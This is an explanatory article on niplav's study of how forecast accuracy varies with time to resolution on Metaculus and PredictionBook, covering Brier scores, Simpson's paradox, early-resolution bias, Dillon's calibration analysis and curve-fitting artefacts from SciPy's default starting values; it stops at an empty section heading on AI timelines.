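# How forecast accuracy changes with time to resolution: niplav's study of Metaculus and PredictionBook

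## The question, the data and the three comparisons

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events and scoring those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Most people would expect forecasts to be less accurate for more distant events, since the weather in two minutes is easier to predict than the weather in six months. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (2022), niplav tested this expectation on the public records of two forecasting websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. niplav is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The study was a response to Luke Muehlhauser's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), which described the track record of long-range forecasts as too vague and too sparse to teach much.

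Whether forecasts are less accurate when made further from resolution depends on which forecasts are compared. On both sites, forecasts on the same question generally improved as its resolution approached. But questions that took longer to resolve did not receive worse forecasts than questions that resolved quickly, and on PredictionBook they received slightly better ones. When niplav pooled all the forecasts regardless of question, those made further from resolution were very slightly less accurate on Metaculus and very slightly more accurate on PredictionBook.

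### Range, horizon and the Brier score

All the questions in the study are binary, with a yes or no answer. A question resolves when someone settles and records the outcome. The range of a forecast is the time from the forecast to the question's resolution. The question range is the time from the question's opening to its resolution, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts on that question. If a question opens on 1 January and resolves on 31 December, a forecast made on 1 December has a range of 30 days, while the question range is 364 days.

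The horizon is the range at which forecasts become no better than guessing. niplav applies the word to a set of forecasts, a single forecaster or a whole website. Finding a horizon requires knowing what score guessing would get, which the scoring rule determines.

niplav used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For N forecasts f with outcomes o:

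Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because (0.5 − 0)² and (0.5 − 1)² are both 0.25.

It is possible to do better than that without knowing anything about the individual questions. Call the share of questions that resolve yes the base rate, b, and suppose a forecaster gives b as the probability every time. On the share b of questions that resolve yes, the score is (1 − b)². On the remaining share, 1 − b, it is b². The average is

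b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

which equals 0.25 when b is one half and is smaller for every other value. Charles Dillon, in a follow-up article for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a case from PredictionBook: among its less active users, 41% of questions resolved yes, so answering 41% to everything would have scored 0.242. That beat the users who had made only one forecast, who averaged 0.245. Dillon also notes that picking a probability at random between 0 and 1 scores about 0.33. "Guessing" can therefore mean 0.33, 0.25 or b(1 − b), and the last of these is the hardest to beat.

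Nuño Sempere, commenting on the study on LessWrong, calculated base rates of about 32% for Metaculus and 38% for PredictionBook. These are shares of forecasts, not of questions as Sempere presented them, because the posted code averages over every row of the data. They put the b(1 − b) mark at about 0.216 for Metaculus and 0.235 for PredictionBook. The actual averages were lower, at 0.171 and 0.161, so both sets of forecasts contained real information.

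A Brier score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecaster. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time, scores 0.09 on those predictions but 0.25 on coin flips, where nobody can do better in the long run. PredictionBook and Metaculus ask different questions and resolve them with different strictness, so niplav put little weight on PredictionBook's lead.

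### History of the study

LessWrong dates niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* 27 May 2022, but the study is older. A list of links under *Announcing the Forecasting Innovation Prize* includes a 26 December 2020 comment on it, Rethink Priorities cites it as "niplav (2020)", and niplav assessed it for LessWrong's review of 2020 posts. niplav has mentioned re-publishing the post, which probably explains the later date. There is also a copy on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

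The first version reached a different result on Metaculus because of a mistake in method. niplav was unsure whether a Brier score for a single forecast was meaningful, and so sorted the forecasts into buckets by range, computed one score per bucket and correlated those scores with the average range of each bucket. The correlation for Metaculus was negative in all four variants, and around −0.2 in the case niplav singled out. A negative correlation means that longer-range forecasts tended to have lower, and therefore better, Brier scores.

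Sempere pointed out that the buckets were unnecessary, because one can regress each forecast's squared error directly on range. This changed the Metaculus correlation from negative to positive, at about 0.02, so longer-range forecasts were very slightly worse. The PredictionBook correlation stayed negative, at about −0.02.

Grouping the forecasts into buckets threw away information, as niplav accepted in reply, and coarser buckets lose more of it. With only two buckets, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1 unless the two scores are equal. The method also gave every bucket the same weight. Most forecasts in the data have short ranges, so a bucket with a handful of long-range forecasts counted as much as one with thousands.

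niplav repeated Sempere's calculation, got the same numbers and rewrote the analysis almost completely, later thanking Sempere for finding "a fatal flaw". In the assessment for the 2020 review, niplav advised against including the post, partly because it had contained large mistakes and partly because the code was in Klong, a language that very few people can read. The current version uses Python. niplav has since rerun it on Metaculus's full records with the help of niplav's *Iqisa* (2023), a library for handling forecasting data.

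### The two websites and their data

PredictionBook opened in 2008 and Metaculus in 2015. Both serve mainly hobbyists, who forecast to practice and build a track record and do not bet money. Metaculus asks question writers for background and explicit resolution criteria, and its moderators and administrators decide the outcome. PredictionBook lets anyone post a question with few requirements. As a result, Metaculus has far fewer questions but many more forecasts on each.

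| | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | about 48,000 | about 44,000 |
| Resolved binary questions | 557 | 13,356 |
| What one point is | a snapshot of the community prediction | one user's forecast |
| Median range | 4.1 months | 3.7 months |
| Longest range | 3.8 years | 10.2 years |
| Average Brier score | 0.171 | 0.161 |

Three quarters of the points from each site have a range of less than a year. Longer ranges are scarce because a forecast enters the data only once its question has resolved, and neither site had existed for long. The study's results for ranges of several years therefore come from a small part of the data.

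The PredictionBook column describes individual forecasts, while the Metaculus column describes snapshots of the community prediction, taken over the life of each question. The community prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, and it was all that Metaculus's public interface provided. One new forecast usually moves this median very little, so neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical. The commenter CharlesD raised this under the post and called the stated sample size "a bit misleading", and niplav agreed. A significance test that treats the snapshots as 48,000 separate forecasts will make weak patterns look far more certain than they are. For many purposes, the relevant sample size is the number of Metaculus questions, which is 557.

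The interface also returned at most 101 snapshots per question. niplav at first suspected a bug in the code, since a question on whether 2016 would be the warmest year on record had drawn 765 forecasts. The cap helps by keeping the most popular questions from dominating. The median Metaculus question has exactly 101 points and the average is 87, so most questions carry similar weight. On PredictionBook, only 7,596 questions had more than one usable forecast, and half of those had three or fewer, which leaves little data for comparing early and late forecasts on the same question.

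PredictionBook's outcomes are less reliable too. Any user can resolve any question, including one they have forecast on, and the question's writer has the final say. niplav warns that this would make the data easy to manipulate.

PredictionBook records both the date by which a question's answer should be known and the date on which someone judged it. niplav measured range up to the second date, to avoid forecasts that seem to come after their own resolution. But users do not always judge promptly. Suppose someone forecasts on 1 March about an event due on 1 April, and nobody judges the question until the following March. The forecast is recorded with a range of a year, although it was made only one month ahead of the event. This suggests that late judging makes some forecasts look longer-range than they were, though niplav did not measure the effect. If short-range forecasts are easier, the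 error would make PredictionBook's long-range scores look better than they should. It is unknown how many questions this affects.

Some forecasts still had negative ranges, meaning they were made after the recorded resolution date. Metaculus sometimes backdates a question's resolution to before the deciding event, so that nobody gains by forecasting while the news is breaking, but the later forecasts stay in the record. PredictionBook users can keep forecasting after a question first resolves. niplav removed all forecasts with negative ranges.

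### The three comparisons in a worked example

niplav explains the three comparisons with two imaginary forecasters, Bessie and Heloïse, and two questions about the weather. It is midnight. The first question is whether it will rain tomorrow, and it resolves after 24 hours. The second is whether the average temperature in a week will be above 20°C, and it resolves after 168 hours. The answer to both turns out to be no, so each Brier score is just the square of the forecast probability. Bessie forecasts at midnight and Heloïse ten hours later.

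| Forecast | Range | Probability of yes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heloïse, rain | 14 hours | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Bessie, rain | 24 hours | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Heloïse, temperature | 158 hours | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Bessie, temperature | 168 hours | 0.95 | 0.9025 |

The comparison *between forecasts* pools all four rows, regardless of which question each came from. The score rises at every step as the range gets longer. The correlation between range and score is 0.86, and a straight line fitted to the points rises by about 0.1 per day. niplav did the same with tens of thousands of points in the real data.

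To compare forecasts *between questions*, niplav averages the scores on each question, so that each question counts once, and examines how the averages vary with question range. The rain question has a question range of 24 hours and an average score of (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05. The temperature question has a question range of 168 hours and an average score of (0.36 + 0.9025)/2 = 0.63125, so the question that took longer to resolve received worse forecasts.

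*Within questions*, we compare later forecasts on a single question with earlier ones to see whether they were better. On the rain question, the score improved from 0.09 to 0.01 in the ten hours between Bessie's forecast and Heloïse's. On the temperature question, it improved from 0.9025 to 0.36. With many questions, niplav fits a separate line to each and averages the slopes, giving more weight to questions with more forecasts. This is the only one of the comparisons that holds the question fixed, which keeps us from mistaking an easy question for good foresight.

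All three comparisons agree in the example, but a small change would make them disagree. Suppose the second question had been whether the average temperature in a week will be above 45°C, and Bessie had said 2% and Heloïse 1%. Heloïse's later forecast is still better on each question, so the result within questions doesn't change. The result between questions reverses, because the average Brier score is now 0.00025 for the week-long question and 0.05 for the rain question. The pooled correlation also turns negative, because the two forecasts with the longest ranges are now about a very easy question.

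## How accuracy varied with range, and why the comparisons disagree

The three comparisons disagree in the real data. The table shows the straight lines niplav fitted for the between-forecasts and between-questions comparisons, with slopes converted from per day to per year. "Full records" refers to the later rerun, which used 228,872 individual Metaculus forecasts on 916 questions instead of snapshots of the community prediction. A plus sign means scores were worse at longer ranges. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if range and score were unrelated.

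| Comparison | Data | Correlation | Change in Brier score per year | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between forecasts | Metaculus snapshots | +0.022 | +0.005 | 0.000002 |
| Between forecasts | Metaculus full records | +0.083 | +0.025 | rounds to 0 |
| Between forecasts | PredictionBook | −0.020 | −0.003 | 0.00002 |
| Between questions | Metaculus snapshots | −0.010 | −0.002 | 0.81 |
| Between questions | Metaculus full records | +0.017 | +0.004 | 0.60 |
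| Between questions | PredictionBook | −0.052 | −0.008 | 0.000000002 |

All of these relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.02 means range accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in scores. Between forecasts, the fitted Metaculus score rises from 0.168 just before resolution to 0.188 at 3.8 years, the longest range in the data. The fitted PredictionBook score falls from 0.164 to 0.130 over ten years. The rerun on the full Metaculus records gave a correlation about four times as large, but range still accounted for only 0.7% of the variance. The rerun included more questions, used individual forecasts and had no cap of 101 points per question, so it is hard to say which of these changes made the correlation larger.

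Comparing different Metaculus questions doesn't show whether accuracy varies with range. The sign of the relationship changed when the analysis was rerun, and both results are consistent with range making no difference. Vasco Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, found a similar result in 1,374 resolved questions, with a correlation of 0.01 and a p-value of 0.71. On PredictionBook, however, longer-range questions received slightly better forecasts.

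The pattern is clearer when forecasts on the same question are compared. On Metaculus, scores worsened by an average of about 0.003 per extra day of range (0.0027 in the rerun). The average within-question correlation in the rerun was 0.19, more than twice the correlation for the pooled forecasts. On PredictionBook, niplav first got a slope of 1.37 per day, which makes no sense on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because some questions had very few forecasts, some of them made moments apart. Keeping only the 849 questions with at least ten forecasts reduced the slope to 0.0025 per day.

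These daily slopes shouldn't be converted to yearly ones. A slope of 0.003 per day is about 0.09 per month, but over a year it would add 1.1 to a score that cannot exceed 1. niplav suspects the cause is treating probabilities linearly instead of on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the slopes also contributes. Suppose one question lasts 10 days and another lasts 1,000, and the score on each improves by 0.2 over its life. The slopes are 0.02 and 0.0002 per day, and their average, 0.0101, is about fifty times too steep for the long question. The averages therefore show that forecasts improved as resolution approached, but not how much accuracy a forecaster loses by looking a year further ahead.

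More recent data show the same improvement over short ranges. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares AI models with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Average Brier scores for both generally improved as resolution approached. Some models were more accurate than the markets at longer ranges, but market prices reflected late news faster and were the most accurate near resolution.

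### Why the p-values mislead

Some of the p-values in the table are tiny even though the correlations are close to zero, partly because points from the same question are not independent. If the community prediction for an event stays at 10% for two years and the event then happens, each snapshot scores 0.81. The test counts these snapshots as about a hundred separate bad forecasts, many of them long-range, although they all come from one unexpected outcome.

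Whether the Metaculus correlation is significant depends on whether we count snapshots or questions. For a weak correlation r and n independent points, the test statistic is about r√n, and values beyond about 2 count as significant. With a correlation of 0.022 and 48,000 snapshots, the statistic is about 4.7. If we count only the 557 questions, it is 0.5, with a p-value of about 0.6. The right statistic is probably between the two, since snapshots of the same question differ in range and probability.

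PredictionBook has far more questions, so the same correction has less effect and gives a p-value of about 0.02 between forecasts. For the full Metaculus records, it gives about 0.01. That figure is still too low, because the forecasts are concentrated on popular questions. The two most popular questions drew about 6,500 forecasts each, together nearly 6% of the total.

This may also explain a result that puzzled niplav. When niplav dropped all Metaculus forecasts with a range under 18 months, the correlation turned negative, with an extremely small p-value. Relatively few questions have forecasts with ranges that long, so a few surprising outcomes could determine the correlation's sign.

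Researchers who study prediction markets have the same problem and now usually correct for it. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) uses one price per market per day and clusters its statistics by market, treating prices from the same market as related. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, shows how much difference this can make. On the exchange Polymarket, prices in large political trades seemed less well calibrated than prices in small ones. The gap was 0.28 on Le's measure, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.54. When Le allowed for trades that shared a market, the interval ran from −0.31 to 1.12, so there may be no gap.

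### Simpson's paradox

The disagreement is due partly to weak evidence and partly to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In the invented example below, the groups are three questions that all resolve no.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Score | Later forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the home side win on Saturday? | 60%, 6 days ahead | 0.36 | 50%, 1 day ahead | 0.25 |
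| Will the minister resign this quarter? | 40%, 90 days ahead | 0.16 | 30%, 20 days ahead | 0.09 |
| Will a new state join the UN within three years? | 10%, 1,000 days ahead | 0.01 | 5%, 300 days ahead | 0.0025 |

The later forecast is better on every question. But the correlation between range and score across all six forecasts is −0.64, which makes long-range forecasts look much better. This happens because the football match is hard to predict even the day before, while the UN question is fairly easy to predict three years ahead.

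Both niplav and Dillon (in the Rethink Priorities study) think this happened on PredictionBook. The signs of the three PredictionBook results are consistent with this, but niplav doubts that the questions differ enough to explain the whole pooled result.

In a comment on niplav's post, Sempere suggested checking this directly by subtracting the average score of all forecasts on a question from each forecast's score. The result measures how much better or worse each forecast was than others on the same question, which removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. In the example, the scores of the two forecasts on the football match become +0.055 and −0.055, and the correlation between score and range across all six forecasts goes from −0.64 to +0.07.

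Sempere ran this check on the real data and found that forecasts made further from resolution were worse on both sites. The correlations were very small, and the p-values, though below 0.001, were again calculated as if all the points were independent. The check also understates the effect, because it adjusts the scores for each question but doesn't adjust the ranges. Adjusting both in the example gives +0.12. Still, differences in difficulty no longer distort the sign, which agrees with the comparison within questions.

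### Why longer questions can look easier

People may choose different subjects for long questions than for short ones. niplav suggests that long questions are often about subjects with well-developed models, such as population or climate, while short ones are more often about markets, elections or the weather. Subject matters more than range in these data. Grilo found average Brier scores of about 0.04 in some Metaculus categories and 0.30 in others, so a modest shift in the mix of subjects could outweigh a slope of a few thousandths per year.

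How calibration changes with range also depends on the subject, and an average over all subjects would hide the differences. Le studied 353 million trades on Polymarket and the US exchange Kalshi, using a measure on which 1 is good calibration and higher values mean that prices are too close to 50%. Between a week and a month before closing, Kalshi's political markets scored 1.83 and its weather markets 1.20. In the last hour, the political markets scored 1.34 and the weather markets 0.69, so late weather prices were too extreme.

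There are too few questions to compare long and short ones within a single category, as niplav proposed. In the artificial intelligence category, Grilo had 33 resolved questions. The correlation between score and question length was 0.03, with a p-value of 0.86, which is very weak evidence either way.

Some things are easier to predict further ahead. niplav's example is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, so its position a second after release is hard to predict, but an hour later it will have stopped and will be hanging straight down. If long questions tend to be about things that settle down, their better scores reflect real foresight, but only about those things.

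Longer-running questions also have a lower base rate of yes outcomes. Grilo found a correlation of −0.129 between the lifespan of a Metaculus question and a yes outcome. A lower base rate makes good scores easier to get without extra skill. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.24 if it is 40%, but 0.16 if it is 20% (lower scores are better).

Grilo's figures for the community prediction show how the set of questions changes as we look further back:

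| Time before resolution | Questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 |

Scores worsen steadily up to a year and then improve at three years. But only 57 questions had been open for three years, and they may have been easier than the other 277 in the one-year row. The last row is based on eight questions. On questions about artificial intelligence, the community prediction did worse throughout, scoring 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months before and 0.254 a year before. The one-year score is no better than always answering 50%, although it comes from only 13 questions.

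### Questions that resolve early

A question like "Will X happen by 2030?" resolves yes as soon as X happens, but usually can't resolve no until 2030. If X could happen at any time, nobody knows in advance when the question will resolve, and the outcome affects the range.

Suppose a site opens 100 such questions, each with a deadline ten years away. A forecaster gives each one 20% on the first day and is perfectly calibrated, so 20 of the events happen, two in each year. The 20 forecasts on events that happen score 0.64 each and the other 80 score 0.04 each, for an average of 0.16.

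Now suppose a researcher downloads the data after three years. Only six questions have resolved, all of them yes, with an average score of 0.64. The other 94 are still open and do not appear in the data. All of a young site's long questions are in this position, so its record will contain too many early surprises until the deadlines pass.

The problem remains even after all 100 forecasts resolve. Ten of them then have a range under five years. All ten are about events that happened, and their Brier scores average 0.64. The other 90 have a longer range and average 0.107, because 80 of them are about events that never happened. Long-range forecasts therefore look far better than short-range ones, although the forecaster made them all on the same day and gave 20% each time to equally likely events. Only 11% of the long-range events happened, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster also seems to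 overestimate how likely events are at long range.

Real data are less extreme, because many questions have a fixed date, such as an election, and others can resolve "no" early, for instance when a candidate drops out. But niplav and Dillon both measured range up to the actual resolution, and neither separated questions with a fixed date from the rest. Early resolution could therefore partly explain why PredictionBook's scores were better at long range and why long-lived Metaculus questions had a lower base rate.

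Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found the same bias in data used to test AI forecasters. One example is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved by 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew they had already resolved. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, but niplav's data was not filtered this way.

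### Dillon's study of calibration

In 2021 Dillon used a version of niplav's code to collect 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook and the community predictions on 798 Metaculus questions. Unlike niplav's study, Dillon's study for Rethink Priorities includes the score that forecasters would have received if they had been perfectly calibrated. For a forecast of probability f, this score is f(1 − f), by the same algebra as for the base rate, so it is low when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

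| Range on PredictionBook | Forecasts | Actual Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Actual scores improved by 0.022 from the top row to the bottom, and calibrated scores improved by almost the same amount. The gain came from people giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% on long-range questions, where their calibration was about as good as at short range. We would expect this if the long-range questions were easier. Dillon also checked whether more experienced users were making the long-range forecasts, and found no difference large enough to matter.

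On Metaculus, scores got worse as the range increased, from 0.151 under a year to 0.167 and then 0.169. The table labels the last two rows "2-4" and "5-10", but they seem to be left over from a table that groups users by number of forecasts. The text gives ranges of one to two years and more than two years, which is consistent with Metaculus being only about six years old at the time.

On both sites, events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap grew with range. Dillon suggests that forecasters neglect base rates. Most PredictionBook questions are about whether a particular thing will happen, and people may be reluctant to give a plausible story a low probability when it has plenty of time to come true. Forecasts of 50% were, if anything, rarer at long range, which counts against another possible explanation, that people fall back on 50% when they know little.

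Incentives may add to this. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who prefers rewards sooner rather than later. If the event happens early, the reward comes early, so that case weighs more heavily in the forecaster's mind. Let p be the true probability, e the probability that the event happens early, and r the extra value of an early reward. Under the Brier score, the best probability to report is

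(p + er) / (1 + er)

which is higher than p whenever e and r are positive and p is below 1. With p = 30%, e = 20% and r = 0.5, it is 36%. The bias can go the other way when early resolution would mean no. Hoga and Lehmann also found strong evidence in tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. It is probably weaker on PredictionBook, which has no prizes or rankings.

To gauge the size of the error, Dillon took forecasters with at least 25 forecasts, split the data in half and fitted corrections to one half. For forecasts made less than a year ahead, the correction turns 50% into 45%. Beyond five years, the formula is 0.8587f − 0.1089, which turns 50% into about 32%, 90% into 66%, and 10% into an impossible −2%. When Dillon applied the corrections to the other half of the data, only the forecasts under a year were well calibrated. Dillon offers the formulas as a rough measure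 of which way people erred and advises against applying them to new forecasts.

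## Estimates of how far ahead forecasts beat guessing

niplav also tried to estimate the horizon, the range at which forecasts become no better than guessing. The estimates run from under two hours to about 10²¹ years, and none of them is reliable. Some depend heavily on the shape of the curve niplav chose, while others come from the default settings of the fitting software.

### Why straight lines cannot give a horizon

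The simplest method would be to extend the fitted straight lines until they reach 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

| Line | Score at five years | Range at which it reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Between forecasts, Metaculus snapshots | 0.19 | 15 years |
| Between forecasts, Metaculus full records | 0.28 | 3.7 years |
| Between forecasts, PredictionBook | 0.15 | never |
| Within questions, Metaculus snapshots | 5.6 | 69 days |

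Any sloped straight line eventually leaves the scale from 0 to 1. The within-question line passes 1 after about ten months, and the PredictionBook line falls below 0 after about 50 years. Even a score that stays above 0.25 would be strange because, as niplav points out, forecasters would have to do worse than chance, which shouldn't happen unless something is actively working against them.

The within-question line is steep partly because short questions dominate the average slope. In the earlier example of a 10-day and a 1,000-day question, a line with the average slope would rise by 0.2 in 20 days, although the same change took 1,000 days on the longer question.

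### The two curves

niplav wanted a curve that never falls as range increases and never goes above 0.25. Ideally it would also start at 0, because the outcome is known at resolution. niplav tried two formulas, where x is the range in days:

Logistic: 0.25 / (1 + exp(sx + i))

Exponential: (1 − bˣ) / 4

In the logistic curve, s is negative and controls how quickly scores get worse, while i is zero or more and controls where the curve starts. The curve starts at 0.125 when i = 0 and lower when i is larger. The exponential curve always starts at 0 and rises more slowly the closer b is to 1.

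Both curves approach 0.25 without reaching it, so niplav defined the horizon as the range at which a curve reaches 0.24. That is roughly the score for giving 51% to whatever ends up happening. For the Metaculus snapshots, the fitted logistic curve has s = −0.002373 and i almost exactly 0. Setting it equal to 0.24 gives

1 + exp(sx) = 0.25 / 0.24, so exp(sx) = 1/24

x = ln(1/24) / s = −3.178 / −0.002373 = 1,339 days

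or about 3.7 years, which niplav gives as 3.6. The cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it to 0.249 would lengthen this horizon to 6.4 years. For the exponential curve, the same cutoff means bˣ = 0.04. The fitted b for Metaculus is 0.958, which gives 75 days.

The table below uses the output of niplav's code. The summary table in niplav's post swaps the Metaculus and PredictionBook figures in three of its six pairs: both pairs for the comparison between questions, and the exponential pair for the comparison between forecasts.

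| Comparison | Data | Logistic horizon | Exponential horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between forecasts | Metaculus snapshots | 1,339 days (3.7 years) | 75 days |
| Between forecasts | Metaculus full records | 638 days (1.7 years) | 111 days |
| Between forecasts | PredictionBook | 6,639 days (18 years) | 1.5 hours |
| Between questions | Metaculus snapshots | 4.6 days | 9.3 days |
| Between questions | PredictionBook | 1.2 days | 1.7 hours |
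| Within questions, median | All three datasets | 4.18 days | 4.64 days |
| Within questions, mean | Metaculus snapshots | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 4.4 years |
| Within questions, mean | Metaculus full records | 1 × 10¹⁸ years | 256 days |
| Within questions, mean | PredictionBook | 1 × 10²¹ years | 123 years |

In the comparison between forecasts, the choice of curve changes the Metaculus horizon from 75 days to 3.7 years, and the PredictionBook horizon from an hour and a half to 18 years. niplav preferred the logistic curve, which fits slightly better on both sites and is more plausible, since people clearly beat guessing on events more than 100 days away.

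But the logistic horizons depend on the rule that i can't be negative. Under this rule the curve can't start above 0.125, although the straight lines put the average score just before resolution at about 0.16. When niplav dropped the rule, the curves started at 0.167 for Metaculus and 0.161 for PredictionBook, and were much flatter. niplav didn't calculate horizons for these curves, but the same formula gives 22 years for Metaculus and over 600 billion years for PredictionBook, where the best curve is a flat line at the average score.

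The 18-year figure is also an extrapolation, because no PredictionBook forecast in the data has a range longer than 10.2 years. niplav suspected that the two sites' horizons differ largely because the Metaculus data end sooner, and warned readers not to believe the numbers too much.

The rerun on Metaculus's full records roughly halved the logistic horizon, from 1,339 days to 638, but lengthened the exponential one from 75 days to 111. In the checklist of which results replicated, niplav wrongly lists the new exponential horizon as about 60 times shorter than the original. niplav probably compared the 111 days with PredictionBook's logistic horizon of 6,639 days, which is about 60 times longer. Metaculus's b rose from 0.958 to 0.972, but the checklist lists it as moving from near 0 to near 1. The value near 0 was PredictionBook's.

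### Horizons produced by default settings

For the comparison within questions, niplav fitted both curves to each question separately. Metaculus, PredictionBook and the rerun all gave the same two median horizons, 4.18 and 4.64 days. Medians from three different datasets are very unlikely to match by chance. niplav noticed the match and suggested that many questions had ended up with s = −1 and i = 1, but didn't explain why.

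These seem to be the values from which the software starts its search. niplav doesn't propose this explanation, but the post's output and the software's code both support it. niplav used curve_fit, a function from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. The function adjusts an initial guess for each parameter until the fit stops improving. niplav set limits on the parameters but gave no initial guesses.

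The documentation gives the default guess as 1 for every parameter, but SciPy's source code works differently when there are limits. A parameter with only an upper limit starts one below it, and a parameter with only a lower limit starts one above it. If there are two limits, the search starts halfway between them. So s starts at −1, i at 1 and b at 0.5. With these values, the horizons are

Logistic: (ln(1/24) − 1) / −1 = 4.178 days

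Exponential: ln(0.04) / ln(0.5) = 4.644 days

which match the medians in the rerun to every digit the code printed.

The search often gets stuck there because both starting curves are practically flat at 0.25 beyond the first few weeks. Suppose a question resolves no, and every forecast from 300 to 100 days before resolution gave it 10%. Each forecast scores 0.01, far better than guessing. But both starting curves equal 0.25 at those ranges, and the computer can't detect the effect of a small change to s, i or b. The search stops immediately and returns a horizon of 4.2 or 4.6 days, even though the forecasts were very good 300 days ahead.

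niplav found that 69% of Metaculus questions had logistic horizons between one and ten days, and interpreted this as most questions becoming impossible to predict almost at once. Many of these horizons are probably just the starting value. The means are no more useful, because a few extreme fits dominate them. A single question accounts for more than half of the 4.4-year exponential mean for Metaculus, and without it the mean would be about two years.

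The search also missed a better curve when niplav compared different Metaculus questions. The average score per question was about 0.17, but the fitted logistic curve is at 0.25 for every question open longer than about five days. The logistic curve can also stay flat at 0.125, which would satisfy niplav's conditions and fit better because it is closer to 0.17. niplav thought the short horizons made sense because, if scores don't get worse with range, the best rising curve must reach its ceiling immediately, but this reasoning leaves out the flat curve.

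According to SciPy's documentation, curve_fit only searches locally, so it can miss a better fit elsewhere. In *scipy.optimize.curve_fit Is Awesome*, niplav praises how little the function requires of the user. A reply to that post mentions the same limitation but adds that it probably won't matter much in practice. In *curve_fit() should require initial values for parameters*, van der Walt (2019) quotes an email objecting that the function "silently chooses initial values" that can be too far off for it to find a solution.

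Another problem with the rerun's comparison between questions was that niplav's code measured range in seconds and never converted it to days. A question open for one day therefore had a range of 86,400, where both starting curves are exactly 0.25. The search couldn't move, so it returned s = −1, i = 1 and b = 0.5 again.

This also explains why the two curves had exactly the same mean squared error, 0.0245, which puzzled niplav ("I have no idea why this should be the case"). Both curves predicted 0.25 for every question. niplav counted the resulting logistic horizon of 4.18 as a successful replication of the earlier 4.6 days, but it only reflects the default settings. The correlation between question range and score is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the units.

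### Which score counts as guessing

The estimated horizon will be wrong if 0.25 is the wrong benchmark, even if the curve fits well. Always forecasting the base rate would score about 0.22 on Metaculus and 0.23 on PredictionBook. With these lower benchmarks, the logistic curve for the Metaculus snapshots gives a horizon of about 2.1 years instead of 3.7, and PredictionBook's horizon falls from 18 years to about 16.

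Whether forecasts beat guessing can depend on the benchmark. Grilo reports that the community prediction on Metaculus's questions about artificial intelligence had an average score of 0.237, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But always giving the base rate for those questions would have scored 0.232, which is better still.

Metaculus's staff disputed that its AI forecasts are close to chance. They found that the forecasts scored 0.207 on a larger set of 64 AI questions. They argued that this should be compared with 0.25, the score for answering 50% on every question, as someone who knows nothing should. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated community prediction scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so a score that close to 0.25 doesn't necessarily mean the forecasting was poor.

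Another argument for 0.25 is that nobody knows the base rate until the questions have resolved. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tested a forecaster who learns the base rate along the way. For each new question, this forecaster predicts the share of yes outcomes so far in the same category, after adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the count. This scored 0.248 on AI questions and 0.247 on all questions, barely better than always answering 50%. The 0.22 benchmark therefore relies on some hindsight. But forecasters who know that most proposed events don't happen should be able to beat 0.25 without knowing anything else about a question.

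The right benchmark probably also changes with range, since longer-running Metaculus questions resolve yes less often. If only 16% of the questions Grilo scored three years before resolution resolved yes, always forecasting 16% would have done about as well as the forecasts' score of 0.133, even though that score looks far better than guessing.

### What a sound estimate would need

A better estimate would follow the same questions over time. For example, it could use questions that were open for at least three years and had a fixed resolution date, and score the forecasts in place three years, one year and one month before that date. Every range would have the same questions, so differences in difficulty couldn't distort the trend. The fixed date would remove the bias from questions that resolve early.

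Each score should then be compared with the score of a simple rule available at the time, such as the base rate among similar questions that had already resolved. The horizon would be the time before resolution at which forecasts stop beating the rule. Finding a horizon within the range of the data wouldn't require fitting a curve. If we did fit one, we should let its starting point and ceiling vary and try several initial guesses. To show how uncertain the result is, we could repeat the calculation on random samples of questions, keeping each question's forecasts together because they aren't independent.

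The main obstacle to locating a horizon is the lack of old questions. Grilo could score only eight questions five years before resolution, which is far too few. If forecasts still beat the simple rule at the longest range that has enough questions, the data would show only that the horizon is longer than that range.

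## Evidence at longer ranges and what follows for AI timelines

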